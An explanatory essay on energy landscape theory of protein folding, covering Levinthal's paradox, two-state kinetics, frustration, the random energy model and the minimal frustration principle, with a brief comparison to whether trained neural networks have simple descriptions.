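# Funneled energy landscapes, minimal frustration and the simplicity of protein folding, with the comparison to trained neural networks

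## Protein folding and what counts as a simple description

A protein is a long, flexible molecule that folds into the compact three-dimensional shape it needs to work in a living cell. Most proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds. Energy landscape theory uses statistical physics to try to explain how they fold so quickly, and why a process with thousands of moving atoms can look, in the laboratory, like a switch with two positions.

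A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which cells use twenty kinds. Amino acids in the chain are called residues, and their order is the protein's sequence. Every residue has the same backbone piece and one of twenty side chains. The bonds along the backbone can rotate, so the chain can take a great many shapes, called conformations. When the chain bends back on itself, two residues that are far apart along it can touch, forming a contact. Contacts between oily side chains matter a good deal because the surrounding water drives these side chains together.

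The native state is the folded structure that a protein adopts under working conditions. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern folding problem to Christian Anfinsen's experiments, which began in the late 1950s. Many proteins turned out to refold in a test tube without outside help, so the amino acid sequence alone must determine the native state.

Energy and entropy determine which shapes a chain spends its time in. Averaging over the positions of the water molecules gives each conformation a single energy E, and the full set of these energies is the energy landscape. Heat keeps the chain moving, and at temperature T the probability of a conformation is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is roughly the energy of one thermal fluctuation. Entropy depends on the number of conformations in a state, and a state with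 Ω conformations has entropy S = k ln Ω. The free energy F = E − TS combines energy and entropy, and the state with the lower free energy is more probable.

Suppose each residue in a 100-residue chain has two possible shapes, and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations is native while all the others share one higher energy. The native conformation then holds half the population when its energy is lower by kT × ln(2¹⁰⁰), or about 69 kT, which is only 0.7 kT per residue. The temperature at which its lower energy balances the greater number of unfolded conformations is called the folding temperature. Above it, most chains are unfolded because there are so many unfolded conformations.

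### Levinthal's argument

That calculation predicts where the chain ends up if it has unlimited time. Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, asked how it gets there in the time it has. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, a 1995 synthesis by Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, gives his argument with deliberately modest numbers. If each of 100 residues can take two shapes, the chain has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conformations. If it needs at least one picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) to try each one, a complete search takes at least about 10¹⁸ seconds, or more than ten billion years.

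Levinthal's own figures were far larger. According to *How to Fold Graciously*, the notes of a talk by Levinthal (1969), a protein of 2,000 atoms would have 6,000 degrees of freedom if nothing constrained the atoms. Known bond geometry cuts this to about 450 for a chain of 150 residues. Even so, he put the number of possible configurations at 10³⁰⁰, and a protein that folds in a few seconds can try perhaps 10⁸ of them. Since he knew that proteins do fold, he concluded that local interactions form quickly and steer the rest of the chain, and that the final structure need not be the one with the lowest free energy.

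His evidence for the second point was an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, which refolds fastest at 37 °C but stays intact up to 90 °C once it has formed. Certain mutants refold only below 37 °C, yet their enzyme also survives up to 90 °C once formed. An enzyme at equilibrium would not behave this way, because its history would make no difference. But the slow step turned out to be the joining of two finished chains, so the example bears more on how proteins assemble than on how one chain folds.

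The search argument wrongly assumes that the chain is equally likely to visit every conformation on its way to the native state. Bryngelson and colleagues show that the argument fails by applying the same reasoning to crystals, which it implies could never form. The assumption would hold on a flat energy landscape with a single low point, like a golf course with one hole. On a real landscape, the chain favours conformations of lower energy. If energy also falls on average as the chain comes to resemble its native state, the landscape is a funnel, and the chain can fold without an exhaustive search.

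How much of a slope would be enough? Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, analysed a simple model and found that an energy penalty of a few kT on each locally wrong shape brings the folding time down to a biologically reasonable size. The two-shape chain gives a feel for why. With no bias, the chain is fully native one time in 10³⁰. Let the correct shape of each residue lie 3 kT below the wrong one, independently of its neighbours, and the fraction becomes [1/(1 + e⁻³)]¹⁰⁰, or about one time in 130. (This is the share of time at equilibrium. The folding time needs the fuller analysis.)

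So Levinthal's number disappears under rather mild assumptions, but a mild bias alone doesn't explain why experiments on many small proteins show two distinct states. If each residue in the toy chain behaved independently, a typical chain would have about 95 residues right and 5 wrong, and warming would shift that count smoothly instead of producing two distinct states.

### Two states and a single exponential

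To watch a protein fold, an experimenter unfolds it with a chemical such as urea and then rapidly dilutes the urea. *The Folding process of Human Profilin-1* describes a typical case. The protein starts in a strong urea solution (5 moles per litre). A mixing device dilutes the solution, and a detector records the sample's fluorescence, which differs between the folded and unfolded protein. At the lowest urea concentration, the signal falls for about five seconds and then stays constant. A single exponential curve fits the whole fall.

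A single exponential is what two states produce. Let U be the unfolded share of the molecules, a the rate at which unfolded molecules fold and b the rate at which folded ones unfold. Then

dU/dt = −aU + b(1 − U),

and the solution approaches its final value as exp(−(a + b)t). Each further state that fills up and empties slowly would normally add another exponential. For a small protein module called the src SH3 domain, *Kinetics and Thermodynamics of Membrane Protein Folding* gives a = 56.7 and b = 0.1 per second, so the approach has a time constant of about 18 milliseconds. The ratio of the two rates also implies a stability, 16 kilojoules per mole. Measurements at equilibrium, where time plays no part, give 17. The agreement is a real test, since an intermediate that held many of the molecules would tend to spoil it.

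Kuwajima (2020), in *The Molten Globule, and Two-State vs. Non-Two-State Folding of Globular Proteins*, lists this kind of agreement among five criteria for two-state folding:

- The protein unfolds in one transition as the temperature or the concentration of denaturant (urea or a similar chemical) rises.
- Its stability and its activation free energies for folding and unfolding vary linearly with the concentration of denaturant.
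- Folding and unfolding each follow a single exponential that accounts for the whole change in signal.
- The rates and the equilibrium measurements agree.
- The heat that a calorimeter records during melting matches the heat one infers from the steepness of the melting curve by assuming two states.

The first protein found to be a two-state folder, as far as Kuwajima knows, was chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, a barley protein of 83 residues, which Jackson and Fersht reported in 1991 as an apparently rare case. But in a database that Kuwajima later helped to build, 89 of 141 proteins are two-state folders. He warns against treating this proportion as representative of proteins in nature, because researchers prefer to study simpler proteins, and 53 of the 89 are single domains taken from larger proteins. The two-state folders are also smaller, averaging 93 residues compared with 139 for the others.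 Pennacchietti, Di Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways*, likewise report that larger proteins, and proteins with several domains, often fold through intermediates.

*Folding versus aggregation* puts the number of small proteins that still fold by a pure two-state mechanism at one or two, because faster mixing and more sensitive methods have revealed partly folded forms even in the simplest cases. Some of those methods detect a form that makes up only 1% of the molecules. Much of the apparent conflict with Kuwajima's 89 probably comes from different detection thresholds, since a form that rare can exist while the kinetics still look like a single exponential. Two-state behaviour can also depend on conditions. BioNumbers' *Kinetic and thermodynamic parameters for the folding of small, monomeric proteins* quotes a 1998 survey by Jackson in which some proteins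 that normally pass through an intermediate fold in two states when conditions change.

The fact to be explained is therefore approximate. For many small proteins, two populations and one exponential account for nearly all the data at the precision of ordinary kinetic experiments.

### The fraction of native contacts

Physicists measure a chain's progress between the two states with an order parameter, a single number that summarises the state of a system with many parts. In a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetisation, the surplus of atomic magnets that point one way. In folding, it is usually Q, the fraction of native contacts, which is the share of residue pairs in contact in the native state that are also in contact in the current conformation.

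A usable definition has to say what touching means. In *Native entanglement misfolding contributes to age-associated structural changes*, two residues form a native contact if they lie more than three places apart along the chain and some pair of their heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) comes within 4.5 ångströms in the native structure, an ångström being a tenth of a nanometre. During a simulation the contact counts as formed while the distance between the two residues' central carbon atoms stays within 1.2 times its native value. The factor of 1.2 allows for thermal jitter. With M native contacts in all, and qᵢⱼ equal to 1 when the contact between residues i and j is formed and 0 otherwise,

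Q = (sum of qᵢⱼ over the native contacts) / M.

Other groups define Q differently. *Is Posttranslational Folding More Efficient Than Refolding from a Denatured State* counts pairs of residues whose central carbons are less than 8 ångströms apart, and Bryngelson and colleagues use a plain count for Q, from 0 to 28 for their model chain. So values of Q from different papers are not always comparable to the second decimal.

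In a toy example, a chain of 24 residues folds back on itself like a hairpin. Residue 1 touches residue 24, residue 2 touches 23, and so on down to residue 10, which touches 15, making ten native contacts. Residues 11 to 14 form the turn. If only the four pairs nearest the turn have closed (10–15, 9–16, 8–17 and 7–18), then Q = 4/10 = 0.4. Q is also 0.4 if the chain has instead closed only the four pairs at its loose ends, leaving a large open loop. An additional contact between residues 3 and 12 would not change Q, because that pair is not in contact in the native state.

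Ten contacts that can each be open or closed make 1,024 patterns, but Q has only eleven possible values. The value 0.4 alone covers 210 patterns (a real chain could not reach all of them), and each pattern covers many conformations. Q therefore omits almost everything about the chain. It is a good order parameter only if the omitted detail hardly affects what the chain does next, and its definition does not guarantee this.

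### Three meanings of "simple description"

Someone who calls protein folding simple may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse because the same proteins illustrate all of them.

The claim that folding is simple may mean that a few variables predict its dynamics. Someone who knew only Q could then forecast a molecule's chance of folding in the next millisecond nearly as well as someone who knew the position of every atom. Baker (2000), in *A surprising simplicity to protein folding*, was similarly optimistic, writing that folding rates and mechanisms appear to depend largely on the topology of the native state, meaning the overall course of the chain through space. But computing Q requires already knowing the native structure. For a chain of 100 residues, this means specifying which of the 4,656 pairs more than three places apart are in contact in that structure.

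The claim may instead be that a short rule leads from sequence to structure. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, has something close to such a rule. Bustamante and colleagues explain that base pairing fixes RNA's local structure and supplies most of the energy, while the term that couples local to overall structure is small, so one can work out the fold in stages. The coupling is not small in proteins, where whether a stretch of chain forms a stable helix depends on what the rest of the molecule packs against it. Nearly seven decades of work have produced no general "folding code" for proteins, and neither has AlphaFold, the machine-learning system that predicts structures from sequences. Bustamante and colleagues credit AlphaFold with largely solving the prediction problem but call it a black box that explains little about how folding happens.

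The most ambitious claim would be that protein folding has a short description covering every atomic detail, but such a description is unlikely. Bryngelson and colleagues write that, at the level of single atoms, the landscape has many local minima, most of them due to small changes such as the rotation of one side chain, which takes an energy of around kT. They describe the energies statistically, by an average and a spread, instead of listing the minima.

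Energy landscape theory offers a small set of variables for describing the dynamics of folding. It does not provide a folding code, so a failure to find one is not evidence against it. AlphaFold's success is not evidence for it either, because a system can predict a protein's final structure without describing how the chain folds.

### Why the question reaches neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting computation, so people who want to reverse-engineer a network have to recover it from the weights, and large models have billions of them. Their chances depend on whether the computation has a short description. Protein folding is a reason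 to hope that it does, because evolution may have selected, from all possible sequences, the rare ones whose folding can be described with a few variables, and training also selects a tiny part of all possible weight settings. But the loss depends on the network's answers, and a low loss does not by itself require the network to compute them in a simple way.

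## Frustration, random chains and the minimal frustration principle

A modest energy bias towards the native state is enough to avoid Levinthal's search. Most amino acid sequences lack this bias because their interactions conflict and give the chain many very different low-energy conformations. Physicists call such conflict "frustration", a word they first used for magnets, where the idea is easiest to see.

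A system is frustrated when no single arrangement satisfies all of its interactions. Take three atomic magnets, or spins, at the corners of a triangle, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Suppose every pair is antiferromagnetic, which means that its energy is −1 when the two spins point in opposite directions and +1 when they point the same way. The total energy is then

E = s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₁.

If spin 1 points up and spin 2 points down, spin 3 has to match one of them. Of the eight possible arrangements, two have all three spins alike and an energy of +3. The other six each leave one pair in conflict and tie for the lowest energy, −1, so no arrangement reaches −3.

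Antiferromagnetic interactions don't always cause frustration. Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes (2013), in *Frustration in Biomolecules*, compare the triangle with a square lattice, on which a checkerboard of up and down spins satisfies every pair. Sherrington (2018), in *Physics and Complexity*, gives a general rule by way of a college dean who has to divide students between two dormitories. Some pairs of students want to live together and others want to live apart. A trio is frustrated if the number of its pairs that want to be apart is odd. (Going round the trio, each such pair requires a change of dormitory, and an odd number of changes cannot lead back to the starting one.)

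A large magnet with a random mixture of aligning and opposing interactions is a spin glass. It has many arrangements with nearly the same low energy, and moving between them requires flipping many spins, some of which were already in favorable orientations. The magnet therefore takes a very long time to settle, and its arrangement at any moment depends on its history.

### How a chain comes to be frustrated

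A protein's backbone ties one interaction to another. In the 24-residue hairpin described earlier, residue 1 touches residue 24, residue 2 touches 23, and so on for ten pairs. Suppose residues 1 and 24 are both oily and attract each other. Once the chain doubles back to bring them together, residue 2 has to sit beside 23 and residue 3 beside 22, whether or not those pairs attract. If half the residues in a random sequence are oily, and only like residues attract, each pair matches about half the time, so all ten match in roughly one sequence in a thousand. Any other sequence has some bad pairs, and sliding one strand along the other gives a different set of them. Bryngelson and colleagues identify this linkage as a general source of frustration in random sequences.

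Conflicts also arise over which residues go inside the folded protein. Ferreiro and colleagues describe a single water-loving residue with oily neighbours on both sides. Burying the oily residues pulls the water-loving one into the interior, where it raises the energy unless it finds a partner there. If the backbone is stiff, leaving it at the surface exposes the oily ones to water. A stretch of chain may also tend to form a helix while its pattern of oily residues suits a flat strand.

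The chain's shape can also obstruct folding. Because the chain cannot pass through itself, two conformations with similar shapes and energies may still be separated by a long rearrangement. *Topological and energetic factors*, a study of small globular proteins, similarly points out that a folding landscape would not be completely smooth even without energetic roughness. The rest of this section concerns energetic conflict, which evolution can change most directly because the conflict depends on the sequence.

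Finding the lowest-energy conformation of an arbitrary sequence is an NP-complete problem, and computer scientists generally believe that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of such problems grows exponentially with their size. Bryngelson and colleagues see two ways natural proteins could still fold. They may settle into structures that do not have the lowest energy, or their sequences may belong to a subset for which the problem is easy. NP-completeness can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it concerns only the worst case. But in experiments on random and designed sequences, most had adopted several folded structures, so reliable folding to a single structure is a property of unusual sequences.

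### The random energy model

To say how unusual those sequences are, we need to describe an ordinary one. Bernard Derrida had introduced the random energy model, a drastically simplified model of spin glasses, and in 1987 Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes applied it to proteins by replacing the energies of individual conformations with random numbers.

In units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, temperature is an energy and entropy is the logarithm of the number of conformations. The chain has e^S₀ compact conformations, and energies are measured relative to their average energy. The model draws the energy of each conformation independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ΔE, the ruggedness of the landscape.

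The Gaussian shape is reasonable because the energy of a compact conformation is a sum of many contacts, some stabilising and some not, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Assuming that the energies are independent is cruder, because two conformations that share most of their contacts must have similar energies. According to Ferreiro and colleagues, the model's criterion for good folding is fairly robust to such correlations.

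Leaving out factors that matter little for a long chain, the number of conformations with energy near E is the total number times the Gaussian probability:

W(E) = e^S₀ × e^(−E²/2ΔE²).

The logarithm of this number is the entropy at energy E:

S(E) = S₀ − E²/2ΔE².

The entropy falls as E moves away from the average, and it reaches zero when only about one conformation is left. This happens at the energy

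E_min = −ΔE√(2S₀),

which is the typical lowest energy of a random chain. The Gaussian curve continues below this point, but the model expects less than one conformation there. (Ferreiro and colleagues print a factor of 1/√2 in their version of this formula, but setting the number of conformations equal to one gives √2.)

Temperature comes in through the Boltzmann factor. The probability of finding the chain at energy E is proportional to W(E) × e^(−E/T), which is largest where the slope of S(E) equals 1/T. The slope is −E/ΔE², so the typical energy at temperature T is

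E = −ΔE²/T.

As the chain cools, its energy falls until it reaches E_min and can go no lower. Setting the two energies equal gives the glass temperature,

Tg = ΔE/√(2S₀).

Below Tg, the chain is stuck in a few conformations of very low energy. These conformations generally have nothing in common, because the model assigns their energies independently. Tg is called the glass temperature by analogy with liquids that cool too fast to crystallise and become trapped in a disordered arrangement, forming a glass.

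Ferreiro and colleagues quote an entropy of 0.6 per residue for collapsed chains with partly formed helices. At that value, a chain of 60 residues has S₀ = 36, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ compact conformations. Its lowest energy is about 8.5ΔE below the average, and Tg is ΔE/8.5.

The chain also moves more slowly as it cools. Bryngelson and colleagues show that the time it takes to escape from a typical low-energy conformation rises steeply and reaches about e^S₀ elementary moves at Tg, which is the time needed to search every compact conformation. So Levinthal's problem is real for a random chain near its glass temperature, even though the landscape is far from flat.

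### Adding a native state

Now give the chain a native state with energy −δE. It counts as a single conformation, with no entropy, so its free energy is also −δE. For the misfolded conformations above Tg, substituting the typical energy into the formulas for S and F = E − TS gives

F = −TS₀ − ΔE²/2T.

At the folding temperature Tf the two free energies are equal, so

δE = TfS₀ + ΔE²/2Tf.

The term TfS₀ offsets the entropy the chain loses by folding. The other term is needed because a misfolded chain spends its time in conformations of lower than average energy, and the native state has to compete with those.

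To compare the native state with the best a random chain can do, write r for the ratio Tf/Tg. Since ΔE = Tg√(2S₀), the depth of the random chain's lowest state is 2S₀Tg, and dividing δE by this depth gives

δE/|E_min| = ½(r + 1/r).

When the native state is exactly as deep as the random chain's lowest state, r is 1 and the chain becomes glassy at the temperature where it would fold. A native state 1% deeper gives r = 1.15, one 11% deeper gives r = 1.6, and one 25% deeper gives r = 2, so r rises fastest when the difference in depth is small.

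The 11% advantage applies to a large energy, so in the 60-residue example it comes to about 5 kTf, enough to make the native state about 150 times as probable as the best single misfolded state at the folding temperature. S₀ and the required advantage both grow in proportion to chain length, but r does not depend on length, which makes it convenient for comparing proteins of different sizes.

*Theory of Protein Folding* (Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes, 1997) reaches the same equation for δE, then gives a simpler approximation for the ratio that is equivalent to dropping the 1/r term. The approximation is accurate only for large r. For a native state 11% deeper than the random chain's lowest state, it gives a ratio of 2.2 instead of 1.6.

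### A good and a bad folder on a lattice

Simulations of very simple chains allow a direct test, because a computer can find the true lowest energy. Bryngelson and colleagues analyse simulations by Nicholas Socci and José Onuchic of 27-bead chains on a cubic lattice. The beads are of two kinds. Two beads that are neighbours on the lattice but not along the chain contribute −3 to the energy if they are alike and −1 if they are different. The most compact conformations fill a 3 × 3 × 3 cube and have 28 such contacts, so no conformation can have an energy below −84. There are 103,346 of these compact conformations, few enough to list them all.

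In the native state of the good folder, all 28 contacts are between beads of the same type, and the energy is −84. Even the bad folder's lowest-energy conformation has four contacts between beads of different types, so its energy is −76.

The two chains differ even more in the conformations just above the native state in energy. For the good folder, most of these have between 18 and 26 of the 28 native contacts. One has an energy of −78 and 26 native contacts, so the chain needs only a small adjustment to finish folding. The bad folder has conformations just above its lowest energy with only 4 to 12 native contacts. One of these has an energy of −72 and 9 native contacts. A chain trapped there has to unfold almost completely before it can refold.

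The six sequences together show how this affects folding. Sequences 002 and 004 have no frustrated contacts in their native states. Socci and Onuchic generated the other four at random, and 013 is the one whose lowest energy matches the bad folder's.

| Sequence | Lowest energy | Fastest folding time (millions of steps) | Tg | Tf | Tf/Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | −84 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.285 | 1.29 |
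| 004 | −84 | 16 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| 005 | −82 | 23 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 006 | −80 | 52 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 007 | −80 | 93 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 013 | −76 | 97 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Tg hardly changes from one sequence to the next, as expected for a quantity that depends on the overall mix of beads. Tf depends on the particular sequence, so changing even a single bead can shift it. One such change turns sequence 005 into sequence 004, which removes the remaining conflict from the native state and raises Tf from 1.15 to 1.26.

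The folding times in the table differ by a factor of only about six, but each is the sequence's time at the temperature where it folds fastest. For the frustrated sequences, that temperature is too high for the native state to be stable, and they become glassy before they are cool enough to stabilize it. The good folders have a range of temperatures in which the native state is stable and the chain still moves freely.

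One weakness of the comparison is that the simulations do not measure Tg independently of folding. Tg here is the temperature at which the folding time reaches about half the longest run, which was 1.08 billion steps. Changing this cut-off by a factor of eight moves Tg by only 10%. A separate calculation from the energies of the compact cubes gives a Tg of about 1.17, which is probably an upper bound. With that value, the ratio for sequence 002 would be 1.1 instead of 1.29.

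The numbers also allow a rough check of the random energy model. Contact energies average −2, with a standard deviation of 1, so the average energy of a cube is −56 and ΔE is about √28, or 5.3. The entropy S₀ is the logarithm of 103,346, or 11.5. The model predicts a lowest energy of about −81 for a random sequence, and the four random sequences have lowest energies between −76 and −82. It predicts a Tg of 1.1, also close to the simulated values.

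The calculation is less accurate for Tf. Measured from the average energy, a native state at −84 is 10% deeper than the predicted lowest energy, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.56, but the simulations give 1.3. The discrepancy probably arises because the calculation counts only perfect cubes as misfolded. Looser conformations add entropy to the unfolded state, which lowers Tf. An 11% energy advantage therefore corresponds to a ratio of 1.6 only for chains that remain compact when unfolded, and a chain that can open up needs a deeper native state to reach the same ratio.

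Six sequences are a small sample, but Ferreiro and colleagues also report a much larger survey of 27-bead chains, published by Mélin and co-workers in 1999. For each sequence, Mélin and co-workers calculated the ratio of the energy gap below the typical competing states to the ruggedness. Sequences with a larger ratio folded faster at a fixed temperature and melted over a narrower temperature range, as two-state proteins do.

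### An estimate for real proteins

Nobody can list every conformation of a real protein, so we have to estimate Tf/Tg indirectly. The usual figure, about 1.6, comes from *Toward an outline of the topography of a realistic protein-folding funnel* (Onuchic, Wolynes and colleagues, 1995), which combined theory with measurements on molten globules. These are compact states of a protein that contain substantial helix but have no fixed overall arrangement. They are probably close to the misfolded conformations that compete with the native state.

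Estimating the ratio Tf/Tg requires the entropy S₀ and the ruggedness of the landscape, ΔE. According to theory, an amino acid in an open chain has an entropy of 2 to 3 k, which collapse and helix formation together reduce to about 0.6 k. Onuchic and colleagues estimated ΔE from measured rates of motion in molten globules. These motions take milliseconds and would be slower in a more rugged landscape. S₀ and ΔE together give the Tg needed for the ratio.

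Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai (1995) use a lattice chain of 27 beads, with three kinds of bead, as a model of a helical protein of 60 residues. Once helix formation has removed much of the protein's freedom, it has only slightly more entropy than the chain. The chain also has a ratio of 1.6. Physicists similarly treat the boiling of water and of methane as the same process on different scales.

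Ferreiro and colleagues, one of whom helped make the original estimate, call it "quite crude". The estimate describes a typical helical protein of about 60 residues, and researchers have measured the relevant motions in surprisingly few molten globules. The entropy comes from theory. With Tf and ΔE fixed, r is proportional to √S₀, so an entropy of 0.9 k per residue instead of 0.6 would raise r from 1.6 to about 2.0, and 0.4 k would lower it to about 1.3.

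If the estimate is even roughly right, proteins work far above their glass temperature. A protein that melts at 60 °C (333 kelvin) would have a glass temperature of about 208 kelvin, or −65 °C.

A more direct comparison comes from Sochava and Smirnova's heat capacity measurements of legumin, a plant storage protein, which Onuchic and colleagues discuss in their 1997 review. The native protein melts at around 410 kelvin. Once melted, the dense material cannot refold as it cools, and it becomes a glass at about 320 kelvin. The ratio of these temperatures is 1.3, which Onuchic and colleagues consider an underestimate for single proteins surrounded by plenty of water. The comparison is imperfect because chains in the bulk material stick to one another as well as to themselves. Still, the measurement does not depend on the theory of helix formation, and it also gives a Tf above Tg. The evidence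 that the ratio exceeds 1 is better than the evidence for any particular value.

### What the principle claims

Bryngelson and Wolynes built their 1987 theory on two postulates, which Bryngelson and colleagues later restated. First, interactions absent from the native state have random energies, as in a random chain. Second, forming a native contact, or putting a stretch of chain into its native local shape, lowers the energy on average, although a particular contact may raise it. They called the second postulate the principle of minimal frustration because it sets natural proteins apart from random chains. They attributed it to evolution, which selects the sequences.

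Wolynes and colleagues write that the interactions of a protein that can fold must have "fewer conflicts than typically expected". Quantitatively, Tf/Tg must be greater than 1. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* relates this ratio to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the energy of the native state lies below the average energy of the misfolded states. In the 60-residue example, a ratio of 1.6 requires a Z-score of 9.4, while the best conformation of a random chain has a Z-score of 8.5.

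Nobuhiro Gō's earlier consistency principle is one of several ideas that are easy to confuse with minimal frustration. It states that the chain's local preferences and the contacts between distant residues favour the same structure. For example, a stretch that tends to form a helix by itself is also a helix in the folded protein. *Theoretical and computational validation of the Kuhn barrier friction mechanism* describes this agreement as the source of the cooperative transition in Gō's account. Bryngelson and colleagues treat the agreement as one of the ways low frustration appears in natural proteins.

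But even when the interactions within one structure don't conflict, another structure can have equally low energy. In the extreme case of a chain of identical residues, every compact shape gives equally good contacts. No pair of residues has a worse contact than any other, but the chain has no particular shape to fold into. Minimal frustration requires the native state to be lower in energy than competing structures by a margin that is large compared with the ruggedness of the landscape.

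This makes the principle sound like a requirement for an energy gap, which Eugene Shakhnovich and co-workers emphasized. In simulations of lattice chains, they related fast folding to the energy gap between the native state and the compact conformation with the next-lowest energy. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* similarly holds that the global minimum must lie many kT below the other minima for the chain to fold in an all-or-none way.

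Bryngelson and colleagues object that the choice of states to compare matters. In a real protein, the next conformation above the native state is usually almost native itself, with perhaps one side chain turned, so the gap between the two does not indicate how well the protein folds. Among the 27-bead chains, for example, the good folder has a conformation only 6 energy units above its native state, hardly more than the 4 units separating the bad folder from its trap. The relevant gap, which they call the stability gap, is between native-like conformations and the lowest-energy conformation that does not resemble the native state. They concede that the two gaps often go together when a simulation considers only fully compact conformations, because a small change to a perfect cube makes it no longer a cube and so excludes it from the comparison. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it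 looks, and Wolynes and colleagues counted a survey of about 200 short sequences, in which Shakhnovich took part, as support for their own analysis.

The right gap guarantees only that the native state is stable. The calculation of r above gave the native state a low energy but gave no advantage to partly native conformations. A landscape with one deep hole and random energies everywhere else would be consistent with that calculation, and the chain would still have to find the hole by searching. Folding is fast because of the second postulate, which implies that the energy falls gradually as native contacts form. In practice, the gap and the slope tend to occur together. If the native energy is a sum over many contacts, a conformation with half of them has about half of the energy advantage.

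The principle also does not require frustration to be absent. Bryngelson and colleagues expected evolution to leave some conflicts in place, either because removing them would interfere with other demands on the protein or because a protein that is stable enough and folds fast enough gains nothing from further improvement. With a ratio of 1.6, the 60-residue example still has a ruggedness of about 5 kTf. (Where the remaining conflicts lie within a protein is a separate subject, as is the question of whether a similar quantity exists for neural networks.)

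### What would refute it

A critic could call this circular, since the principle explains folding by a funnel and the evidence for the funnel is that proteins fold. Loose definitions have made this criticism easier to make. *Funnels in Energy Landscapes* (2007) points out that the funnel, though very influential, had no clear mathematical definition, and proposes one based on energy minima and the saddle points that separate them. Bryngelson and colleagues themselves describe the stability gap as a "tautological consequence" of the principle. In *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, Gianni, Freiberger and colleagues (2021) describe proteins that form non-native structures on the way to folding as exceptions that corroborate the general picture. If every exception supported the principle, no observation could be evidence against it.

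The charge holds for some of the definitions, but not for the claim that natural proteins have a property that random chains lack. Tf and Tg are separate quantities that can both, in principle, be measured. The principle would be false if the misfolded states of ordinary, fast-folding proteins became glassy at or above the temperature at which those proteins fold, and the legumin measurements could have shown this.

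Random sequences provide another test. The early experiments on random and designed sequences mostly found several structures per sequence, which suggests that most random sequences do not fold to a single structure as reliably as natural proteins do. If they did, natural proteins might still have funneled landscapes, but an unusual lack of conflict would not be the reason, and there would be nothing for selection to explain.

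Researchers can use mutations to test the principle on individual natural proteins. Ferreiro and colleagues argue that on a landscape full of traps, a mutation would change the stability of both the traps and the native state, so the folding rate would change unpredictably. On a funneled landscape the important interactions are the native ones, so mutations that destabilise the native state should slow folding in a regular way. Experiments find an imperfect correlation between the loss of stability and the slowing of folding. Even this is surprising by the standards of small-molecule chemistry, where a change in a product's stability is often a poor predictor of how fast it forms.

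Gianni and colleagues report that proteins with the same structure but very different sequences pass through structurally similar transition states, the partly folded conformations at the top of the barrier. If traps controlled folding, these proteins should fold differently, because traps depend on the details of the sequence. Models that include only native interactions generally predict these transition states well.

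Richard Goldstein, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes tested the principle in practice. They adjusted the parameters of an energy function to maximise Tf/Tg, then used it to predict protein structures. According to Bryngelson and colleagues, the predictions were excellent by the standards of the time. That success would be hard to explain unless native structures were clearly lower in energy than competing structures, though it shows this only for the model's simplified energies.

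These results could have contradicted the principle. They instead support low frustration in most of the proteins studied, but they do not determine the amount. Ferreiro and colleagues acknowledge that models with no energetic frustration already match the kinetic experiments too closely for those experiments to show how much frustration remains.

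## How a funnel reduces folding to one coordinate

When a protein's interactions have few conflicts, its energy falls on average as native contacts form. Because of this slope, a single curve can replace a landscape of astronomically many conformations. This curve, the free-energy profile F(Q), gives the free energy of all the conformations that have the same fraction of native contacts, Q. Its shape shows whether the chain has two distinct states. Together with the speed at which Q changes, it also predicts how long folding takes.

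### Building the profile

The conformations can be grouped by their value of Q, with e^S(Q) conformations in each group, so that S(Q) is the group's entropy. Bryngelson and colleagues assume that the energies within a group follow a Gaussian distribution with average E(Q) and standard deviation ΔE(Q), which amounts to applying the random energy model separately at each value of Q.

The probability of finding the chain in a group is proportional to the sum of the Boltzmann factors e^(−E/T) of its members. For a Gaussian distribution this sum is

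Z(Q) = e^S(Q) × e^(−E(Q)/T + ΔE(Q)²/2T²),

and the free energy is −T times its logarithm:

F(Q) = E(Q) − TS(Q) − ΔE(Q)²/2T.

The first term, E(Q), is an average that counts every conformation in the group equally, however improbable. The second term, TS(Q), depends only on how many conformations the group contains.

The last term is the same correction as for the misfolded states of a random chain, applied within each group. The chain is mostly found in conformations with energies about ΔE(Q)²/T below the group's average, and their lower entropy cancels half of that energy gain.

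### A worked example

The 60-residue chain used earlier has realistic values, with an entropy of 36 when misfolded and a Tf/Tg of 1.6. In units of the folding temperature, its native state lies about 50 below the average energy of the misfolded conformations, and ΔE² is about 28.

*Understanding protein folding with energy landscape theory* (Plotkin and Onuchic, 2002) assumes, as a first approximation, that the average energy falls in proportion to Q, while the entropy and ΔE² shrink in proportion to 1 − Q. The table gives each term at the folding temperature under these assumptions, and its last two columns repeat the calculation for a chain that loses its entropy earlier.

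| Q | E | ΔE²/2T | TS, straight line | F, straight line | TS, early loss | F, early loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 36 | −50 | 36 | −50 |
| 0.25 | −12.5 | 10.5 | 27 | −50 | 23 | −46 |
| 0.5 | −25 | 7 | 18 | −50 | 13 | −45 |
| 0.75 | −37.5 | 3.5 | 9 | −50 | 5 | −46 |
| 1 | −50 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

With straight lines, F is −50 at every value of Q. The gain in energy exactly offsets the other two terms, so the chain is equally likely to have any value of Q. Warming or cooling the chain tilts the line for F but keeps it straight, so this chain has no barrier and no separate folded and unfolded states.

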